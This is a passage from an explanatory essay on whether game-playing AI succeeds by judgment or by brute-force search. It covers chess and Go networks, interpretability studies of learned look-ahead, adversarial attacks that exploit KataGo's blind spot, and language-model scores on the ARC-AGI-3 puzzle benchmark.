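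Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version only on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.80% of 100,000 puzzles, compared with the original's 93.85%, but became much worse at chess. Its rating fell by 258 points, and it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original, with 101 draws. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. Another relevant difference is that a puzzle always has a winning solution, while most positions in a game have none. The result weakens the case for treating puzzle scores, including the DeepMind network's 95.4%, as a measure of general strength.

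The original Chessformer's failures suggest why even a short search helps so much. It found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three and only 58.0% of those in five. These are forced sequences, which a search can find by working through the moves. In 71% of the puzzle positions where the network chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, so a search comparing its top two moves a few moves deep would have had a good chance of correcting the mistake.

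### Trading training for search

A program's developers can spend computation in advance, on training a better network, or during the game, on a longer search. Wang and colleagues' data on KataGo show how the two trade off. When they plotted rating against the logarithm of the number of visits, each network gave a nearly straight line, and the lines for different networks had similar shapes. Roughly, then,

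rating ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(visits)

where *a* depends on the network and *b* is the gain from doubling the search. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is about 5.6 doublings and adds about 834 points, so *b* is close to 148. If further training raises *a* by 296 points, the new network can match the old one with a quarter of the search.

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much search could be replaced by training, using small AlphaZero-type programs that played the board game Hex. He found that a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, and that this held until hardly any search was left.

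The amount of search needed to make up for a weaker network varies, and even a large increase may not be enough. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also reports on a much smaller network trained to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches a move, the small network reached a rating of 2,873, still below the full network's rating of about 3,114 with only 10,000. Returns from search also diminish. The last tenfold increase added just 137 points to the full network's rating.

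Monroe and Chalmers describe a more extreme case, in which their network assessed a position better without search than Stockfish did with it. Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break through. The network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the position as an easy win, and it kept doing so for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example because it was striking, and there are plenty of tactical positions where Stockfish would do far better than the network.

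### Judgment or stored computation

The obvious objection to calling any of this judgment is that the search has only moved from play to training. DeepMind's network learned from labels that took Stockfish 24 years of processor time to produce. The network saves about a second and a half per move compared with the Stockfish version that taught it, so it would have to play more than 500 million moves before the time saved equalled the time spent on the labels. Chessformer also learned from games played with search. Monroe and colleagues found that the design of the network that produced those games made almost no difference, and concluded that the strength of the searching teacher mattered far more.

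The objection is right that the networks' strength without search is largely stored computation, and it would be misleading to present them as having worked out chess without brute force. DeepMind's network is also much weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, with an expected score of about 8% against it.

But a network can rely on stored computation and still have judgment. It has to apply what it has stored to positions that neither it nor its teacher has seen, and it does so well enough to beat strong human players at blitz. Neither its speed nor the number of continuations it examines during play can explain that, so these networks have some judgment.

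The margin by which full programs beat the best humans is harder to classify as judgment or brute force, because no network without search has been shown to have that margin. Chess programs usually search so many positions that quantity has to be a large part of the explanation. Go programs can need surprisingly little search. KataGo passes the best human at somewhere around 128 playouts a move, and each playout typically adds one position to the tree. A person examining two positions a second could get through that many in 64 seconds, and professionals often think for longer than that over a difficult move. KataGo does far more arithmetic on each position, but it doesn't need to examine more positions than a person could, so its advantage at that level has to come mostly from choosing the right positions and evaluating them well.

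## What the networks have learned, and what experts learn from them

A chess network that plays without search still does a great deal of arithmetic to choose each move. Some of that arithmetic could amount to working through a line of play, for example one in which a knight moves, a pawn takes it and a rook gives mate. If so, "searchless" would describe only how people run the network, and its quick choices would rest partly on calculation.

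### Reading a network's activations

These networks work in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into the next. A probe is a small formula that tries to read a fact off the activations at one layer. For a yes-or-no fact it computes

probability = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*)

where **z** is the list of activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers adjust **w** and *b* on example positions and leave the network itself alone. If the probe then does well on new positions, the layer holds the information in an accessible form.

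In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained many such probes on AlphaZero's network. One predicted whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. The researchers took this as a sign that the network looks at least one step ahead.

Probes can mislead. An elaborate probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers also test it on a network with random weights. A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its move, so researchers have to alter the activations and see what changes.

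### Three lines of evidence for look-ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used both methods on Leela's policy network, which keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares through all 15 layers. In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then mates on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter a great deal to its choice of first move, but it should matter little if the network has only learned that knight sacrifices near a king tend to work.

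They tested this by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the original position.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" copy with one small change, such as a missing piece, that alters which move is best.
3. Run the original again, but overwrite the activations of one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy.
4. Measure how much less likely the network now makes the right move.

The researchers picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's answer and a small effect on a weaker network's, so that superficial differences would not drive the result. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the right move. About two-thirds of the way through the network, overwriting the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A move that started at 50% would fall to

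1/(1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%

The squares involved in the first move and in the corruption also mattered, as one would expect. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each position lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce the same move's probability from 50% to 37%.

The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. One head often carried information from the landing square of the player's second move back to that of the first. Cutting this connection, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the second landing square, so the network could no longer use them to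 register, for example, what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the player's second move would land, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The 92% was measured on selected puzzles, so it isn't the rate at which Leela foresees its own moves in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve or that Leela itself got wrong, and kept about 22,500. Each has a single best line, so there is a definite second move to predict, which many quiet positions lack. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to in 83% of the selected puzzles, against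 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in those where it lands elsewhere. The experiments show that the network looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so or whether it compares one line with another.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines how far ahead a network looks and whether it considers alternative lines. Jenner and colleagues had studied the third half-move of a line, and Cruz extended this to the fifth and the seventh, which is the player's fourth move. Probes recovered some information about the seventh half-move, but their accuracy was low, and Cruz places the network's limit near there.

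The results varied considerably with the type of puzzle. The attention head that stood out in the earlier work mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. When the first three half-moves all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. Cruz thinks the network handles the third, fifth and seventh half-moves by similar means, which suggests a reusable procedure. But a procedure that depends so much on where the pieces land is quite different from a general search like Stockfish's, and may be closer to a set of learned routines for common combinations.

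Cruz also reports evidence, from 609 further puzzles, that the network considers more than one line. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the alternative. This would be expected if the network were considering both, but it could also happen if the second move had simply ranked second.

### Winning moves that do not survive to the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested what Leela's network would play if it stopped early. They passed each layer's activations to the part of the network that outputs move probabilities, skipping the layers in between. As more layers are used, play improves slowly and then quickly. The rating is 1082 four layers before the end, 1670 one layer before the end, and 2268 for the complete network.

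In thousands of puzzles, however, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the complete network did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In about two-thirds of them, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

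The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. All three lines of evidence reappeared, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could predict the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In the late layers, however, the balance shifted from attack towards defence, with more probability going to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at one late layer in the direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

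The caution is probably useful in most games. The last layer adds about 600 points of strength, and on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the intervention made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved, though it also solved 519 that it had previously failed. Leela also finds the forgotten moves when given enough ordinary search, presumably because the search turns up a concrete line that outweighs a general preference for safety.

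These experiments complicate Dreyfus's division between noticing what looks promising and counting out moves. In Leela's network, some of what looks from outside like noticing involves following a line for a few half-moves within a single run, so a good rating without search is not evidence of pure pattern recognition. But the internal look-ahead found so far is too small to count as brute force. A line of seven half-moves and an alternative to it contain fewer positions than the 44 that one of De Groot's masters looked at, though the network might follow other lines that nobody has thought to look for. The forgotten puzzles also resemble the familiar case of a human player who sees a sacrifice, works out that it wins and still plays safe, letting intuition overrule calculation.

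### Human concepts in a self-taught program

Knowing that a network sometimes calculates doesn't tell us what it is evaluating. AlphaZero is a good test case because it never saw a human game. McGrath and colleagues took the components of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops, and probed for them at every layer and at many points in training. Most of the concepts were hard to read from the untrained network, but many became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

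They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output using only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights in the formula settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. Material came to matter early in training, and king safety and mobility later. Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He described much the same order: first a crude grasp of material, then a better sense of which attacks on the king would succeed.

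This is some evidence that AlphaZero's network assesses positions in terms a chess teacher would recognise, and it needs no search during play to produce those assessments. But these probes show only correlation. Most of the human concepts could already be read from the first half of the network, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of what they found in the later layers. Stockfish's measure of threats also matched the network's activations less well late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. Human concepts may explain only the part of AlphaZero's evaluation that it shares with people, which would leave its advantage over them unexplained.

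### Move 37

The 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol is the most famous example of play that may go beyond human knowledge. It surprised Lee and the commentators and proved exceptionally strong. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose it.

That figure suggests that Move 37, often cited as proof of machine intuition, was a product of search and evaluation together. The estimate presumably came from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games. If so, the network initially rated it very unlikely, and the move became the top choice only through search guided by the value network.

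Experts' astonishment at a program's play doesn't show whether it relies on judgment or brute force, either. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes how, in the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then denied Kasparov any counterplay. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he accused IBM of cheating, but Deep Blue depended on an enormous search.

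A person can't copy a program's search, so anyone who plays better after studying its games must have learned something from it that is compact enough for a human to use, such as a better way of evaluating positions or a better choice of moves to consider. In that case, the program's advantage would not come only from how much it searches.

This argument has two weak points. Players might memorise the program's moves without understanding them, in which case they learn only the results of its searches. And a real idea can be easy to learn even if only an enormous search could have found it. People could learn a great deal from Shannon's dictionary of correct moves by studying its entries and noticing patterns that are not written in it.

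### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that are missing from human play, and to teach them. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, so that anything they found would have come late in training. For each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's activations such that

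**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at every step, where **z**⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and **z**⁻ for those along a rejected one. They kept **v** as simple as possible. Such a direction is a candidate concept, something that the preferred plan has more of. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality runs the other way.

Most candidate concepts failed one of two filters. For the first, the researchers used examples of each concept to train an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving it. They kept the concept only if this training helped with new examples more than training on random positions did. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because positions from human games could account for them as well as positions from AlphaZero's games could.

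Four grandmasters then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no label or explanation of the concept, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players improved after the lesson, with scores rising from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The final puzzles were new, so the players can't have been repeating moves they had just seen.

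One of the concepts combines improving one's own pieces with creating small weaknesses in the opponent's position. In one puzzle the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move near Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one line that follows, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on this concept.

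The gains are less certain than they look. The players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because results with that average and that mix of gains, ties and losses cannot have a standard error much below 0.3. If the error were that low, the average gain would still be more than twice as large. The study also had no comparison group that took both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's lines may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they think players of this standard do so anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

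The scoring is another complication, because a player who learned only to guess which moves AlphaZero would choose would also improve. It could also hide learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but played something else. One player had understood AlphaZero's plan of playing a pawn down in return for space, but in a new puzzle on the same theme rejected the right move because of a reply with which Black tries to keep the extra material.

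The 2023 version also observes that a machine can't pass its computing capacity to a person, but that people can learn ideas found with its help. The experiment fits this description, because search produced both the lines from which the researchers extracted the concepts and the lines the grandmasters studied. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that some of AlphaZero's strength comes from ideas people can use without search, but it can't show that the network would have learned those ideas without search. The filters also favoured ideas that are easy to teach, so the results give little indication of how much of AlphaZero's lead the surviving concepts account for.

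### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017 and said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If programs had found some of that truth and people could learn it, human play should have improved once strong programs became available.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at about two points above its old level. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

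The timing alone could be a coincidence, but Shin and colleagues found a natural experiment in South Korea. Go players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may also affect a player's study in other ways, but the comparison makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

It does not show what the players learned. They may only have memorised openings. A professional can look up a program's preferred replies at home and play them the next day with no better understanding of the position. Younger players might gain more because they memorise more easily or use the software more. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* gives some support to this view. When researchers replayed 300 years of human games through a program similar to AlphaGo Zero,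 its choices matched the human moves more and more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. One hypothesis is that people have been copying the program's solutions.

The same record offers some evidence of the programs' judgment. Before there was any program to copy, human players were already slowly moving towards the moves that a self-taught program chooses. That would be odd if those choices made sense only to a player capable of an enormous search.

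Agreeing with a program is still not the same as playing well. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different starting points, the runs differed on a well-known choice for Black in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. One run gave 92.8% to one reply and another gave 89.2% to the other, though many experts consider the two equally good. Someone who copied either network would pick up an arbitrary preference from its training along with its knowledge.

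Novelty in human play does not rule out memorisation, because a move can be new to human games and still come straight from a program that the player consulted the night before. Shin and colleagues also found that more novel play went with better decisions after the new programs arrived. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites their finding of a remarkable increase in opening innovation in human games between 2018 and 2021, but openings are the easiest part of the game to prepare with a program. Better choices in the middle game would be stronger evidence of understanding, because by then the two players have usually reached a position that neither has seen before and must apply what they learned without the program's search.

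## Unfamiliar positions and unfamiliar games

Programs also reach middle-game positions unlike any they trained on. In ordinary games this happens by accident, and strong programs usually play well anyway. To find out how badly a program can play, researchers need an opponent that steers towards such positions on purpose. Wang and colleagues trained one against KataGo.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

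The attacker learned from games against KataGo instead of from self-play. KataGo's network stayed fixed, and the attacker trained only on its own turns. Its tree search differed from the usual kind by using KataGo's own policy network to choose KataGo's replies. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

The attacker began with random play and would have learned little from losing every game to the strongest version of KataGo, so the researchers started it against versions from early in KataGo's training. They moved it to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, and later gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

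The first attacker won by exploiting a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it, even hopeless ones. The attacker secured a small corner, scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area, and induced KataGo to pass too early. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

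They repeated the training against the protected version, and the second attacker found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when nothing can save the group.

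Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human player. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it.

### Why more search was not a cure

Wang and colleagues then raised KataGo's search far beyond normal use. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits a move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 visits a move throughout, and more visits did not help it, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

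More search helped KataGo, but less than it normally would. When KataGo went from 4,096 visits to ten million, the attacker's win rate fell from 97.3% to 72%, which corresponds to a gain of about 460 Elo points for KataGo. That increase in search is about 11 doublings. At KataGo's usual gain of roughly 148 points per doubling, it would add more than 1,600 points against an ordinary opponent, although the gains probably shrink at such depths.

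The likely reason is that the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. If the network rates almost every position before the capture as a sure win, another million evaluations mostly repeat the mistake. The search can correct it only by following a line all the way to the capture, but it spends few visits on lines the network gives little weight. In the five-move checkmates that Chessformer missed, by contrast, a few moves of search would reach an unmistakable result.

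Search alone therefore doesn't explain KataGo's usual strength against people, because even with ten million visits a move it could still lose to an opponent that amateurs beat. Searching doesn't help KataGo much unless its evaluation is already roughly right.

### The attack by hand, and the repairs

Kellin Pelrine, one of the paper's authors, whom the others call their resident Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On an online Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving it nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another Go program, when they searched with 100,000 visits per move.

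Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. The computer attacker, however, transferred poorly, winning only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because its search predicted KataGo's replies. People learned a general plan from its games, which they could adapt to each opponent.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo searching only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about 50% to its training. It won 47% of 400 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000. The attacker still captured rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

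*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version, again at 4,096 visits a move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training, along with positions from a different attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger and more oblong ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits a move.

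These win rates don't show whether KataGo was becoming easier or harder to beat, because each version faced a different attacker. None of the later attackers did as well as the first had against the original program, and the researchers think the extra training may be narrowing the range of attacks that work. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, but it had not done so by May 2024.

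### Did KataGo ever understand capture?

KataGo's failure to see that a huge group is being surrounded may seem to show that it never understood Go. Any beginner knows that surrounded stones are captured, and people who play the attacker avoid KataGo's mistakes. On this view, KataGo does not understand capture, and its success elsewhere must come from a vast stock of patterns.

KataGo must have a generally sound grasp of capture, because it beats professionals in positions that neither side has seen before. The fault also seems to be quite specific. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke the ring. Clear differences appeared only from one layer onwards and only in a few of that layer's components. The developers' extra training changed the same components.

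The evidence strongly supports a more limited conclusion, that KataGo's judgment of when a group is safe works for the shapes that come up in self-play but isn't the general rule that a person learns in the first lesson. Someone who understands why a ring of stones is in danger will also see the danger in a bigger or more oblong ring. KataGo had to learn the larger ring separately because training on thousands of smaller ones was not enough.

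One reply is that human experts have blind spots too, but the examples don't show that a weak player could repeatedly beat a grandmaster with one trick. Grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's puzzles, and chess masters remember randomly placed pieces little better than novices do, but those tasks are hard for nearly everyone.

The equivalent experiment couldn't be run on a person, because it would require a grandmaster who never learned from a defeat and an opponent who could play that grandmaster for years and consult a copy of the grandmaster's instincts between moves. Under those conditions, people might also turn out to have absurd weaknesses. In ordinary play, a professional who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. The reply therefore weakens the claim that only machines have such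 blind spots, but it leaves a large difference in how quickly people and machines recover, which is part of what Chollet means by intelligence.

Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, but the problem extends beyond KataGo's design. They cite a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero. The attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 search visits per move.

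### Language models in games they were not built for

KataGo can play only Go. A general-purpose language model can attempt almost any game described or shown to it, without training specifically for it, so a good result in a new game would be evidence of transfer.

Companies and enthusiasts have reported many such results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol finished the adventure game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The model also beat the card game Slay the Spire and completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Strands Agents, which makes software for running such models, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished Pokémon FireRed.

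These achievements are weak evidence that AI can cope with the unfamiliar. Pokémon FireRed came out in 2004, and players' detailed guides to it may be in a language model's training data. Finishing the game also falls far short of playing it better than an expert. OpenAI gives a stronger example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ends. But the model could still have used information about the first game, and one win without a count of the losses is little evidence of how reliably it plays.

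### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a more systematic test. It is the third in a series of benchmarks that Chollet created and the ARC Prize Foundation maintains. It consists of puzzle games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of actions, and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each new level combines the game's mechanics in harder ways.

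According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions. Withholding most of the games from the public prevents models from memorising their solutions.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes it useful for telling judgment from brute force. An agent that tried random actions for long enough would solve many levels by chance, and this approach could succeed in the 2025 preview version. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

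*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the full benchmark, scores each completed level by

(*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions in a human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. A level that a person solves in 100 actions would earn an agent 0.01% if it took 10,000. Later levels count for more. Giving up on an attempt is not free either, because restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

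The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level. An ordinary player therefore scores well below 100%. For example, someone who always needed 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%, which is OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score on the public games. The benchmark compares models with ordinary people who are new to a game, and nobody is yet an expert at it.

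### From half a percent to nearly everything

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, and the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited the jump to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 translated the puzzles into algebra, and in one case worked out equations for reflections. By then, AI models had solved six of the 25 public games.

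Part of the early gap between people and models may have had more to do with seeing than with learning. In an experiment described in *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers replaced the grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. People no longer needed fewer steps than models in these versions. Five games are a small sample, and some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, so the text versions were not exact copies. Still, a model can fail because it misreads the grid, and its score won't distinguish that from a failure to learn the game.

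OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored both 62.7% and 99.9% in September, on the same semi-private games. The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model, returns the model's actions, and decides what the model can remember from one turn to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both harnesses at each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

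| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It keeps whatever notes the model writes from turn to turn, but discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and when the record of a game gets too long, it replaces it with a summary.

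OpenAI had argued for these two changes in July, after looking into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. In the official harness of the time, the model had to work out the game afresh before every action, using only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without special settings keeps comparisons between models fair.

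Both sides have a point, because the harnesses suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is the right one for ranking models, so 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing 7.8% with 99.9%. The Provider Adapter seems closer to fair for comparing models with people. A person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and a test that wiped this memory after every move would be a poor measure of their judgment.

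Astra achieved the higher score with less computation. In the cases where it solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (words or fragments of words) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster.

In the table, longer reasoning helps mainly with the Standard harness, where going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score, though oddly the model does better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, effort makes hardly any difference. Longer reasoning seems to matter most when the model has to reconstruct its earlier reasoning each time. The adapter also helps a lot with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to keep. The reason for this is less clear, but most of that gain may come from how the adapter handles the record of the game.

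### Few actions, but how much thinking?

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep using more actions than people even after models could complete the games. Astra did not complete the levels by blind trial and error, at least not in the game itself.

The score counts only the actions a model submits, so it doesn't measure trial and error between them. A model that has worked out a game's rules can try hundreds of plans in its reasoning and submit only the best one. Astra's notes from the Standard harness suggest that it does some of this. It recorded the positions of objects and the rules for how they interact in algebraic shorthand, then wrote out sequences of several moves. In a separate test where Astra could also run its own programs, it wrote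 search algorithms for some of the games. For a maze with guards, it built a route-finder, then added separate programs for combat and the guards' patrols.

Working out a game's rules from a few observations is closer to judgment, while searching through plans once the rules are known is closer to brute force. The search depends on getting the rules right, because plans based on the wrong rules would fail. Every experiment in these games uses an action, so Astra's low action counts are good evidence that it infers the rules well from few observations. They don't show how much planning it does afterwards. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if that covers each of the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

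Other developers soon matched the result or claimed to. Strands Agents says its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a company's claim about its own product, and the score is comparable with Astra's only if the games were the same. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. These scores probably come from harnesses like the Provider Adapter, so they shouldn't be read as progress from Astra's 62.7%.

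Many smaller models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. The version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash released in October scored only 5.81%, despite scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which has puzzles but no games to explore. ARC Prize describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern among the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as a person once they have grasped how a game works. That would help explain how scores could rise from near zero to near the maximum in six months.

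It is harder to say whether the hidden games were truly unfamiliar to the models and their developers. The developers had not seen the semi-private games, but they could study 25 public ones and train a model on invented games in the same style. Such training would make a high score weaker evidence of general ability, though the model would still have to discover each game's particular rules.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. The games also have no opponent looking for the model's weaknesses. In 2022, KataGo would have passed almost any test of ordinary Go positions, and researchers discovered its blind spot only by training an attacker to find it. A score of 100% on games designed to be fair doesn't rule out a similar blind spot in a language model.

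## Bluffing, hidden information and reading opponents

The poker programs that have beaten top professionals make little use of their opponents' habits, although deciding whether an opponent with hidden cards is bluffing seems to call for judgment of people. The programs are designed to compute a way of playing that nobody can beat on average.

### Why ordinary search fails

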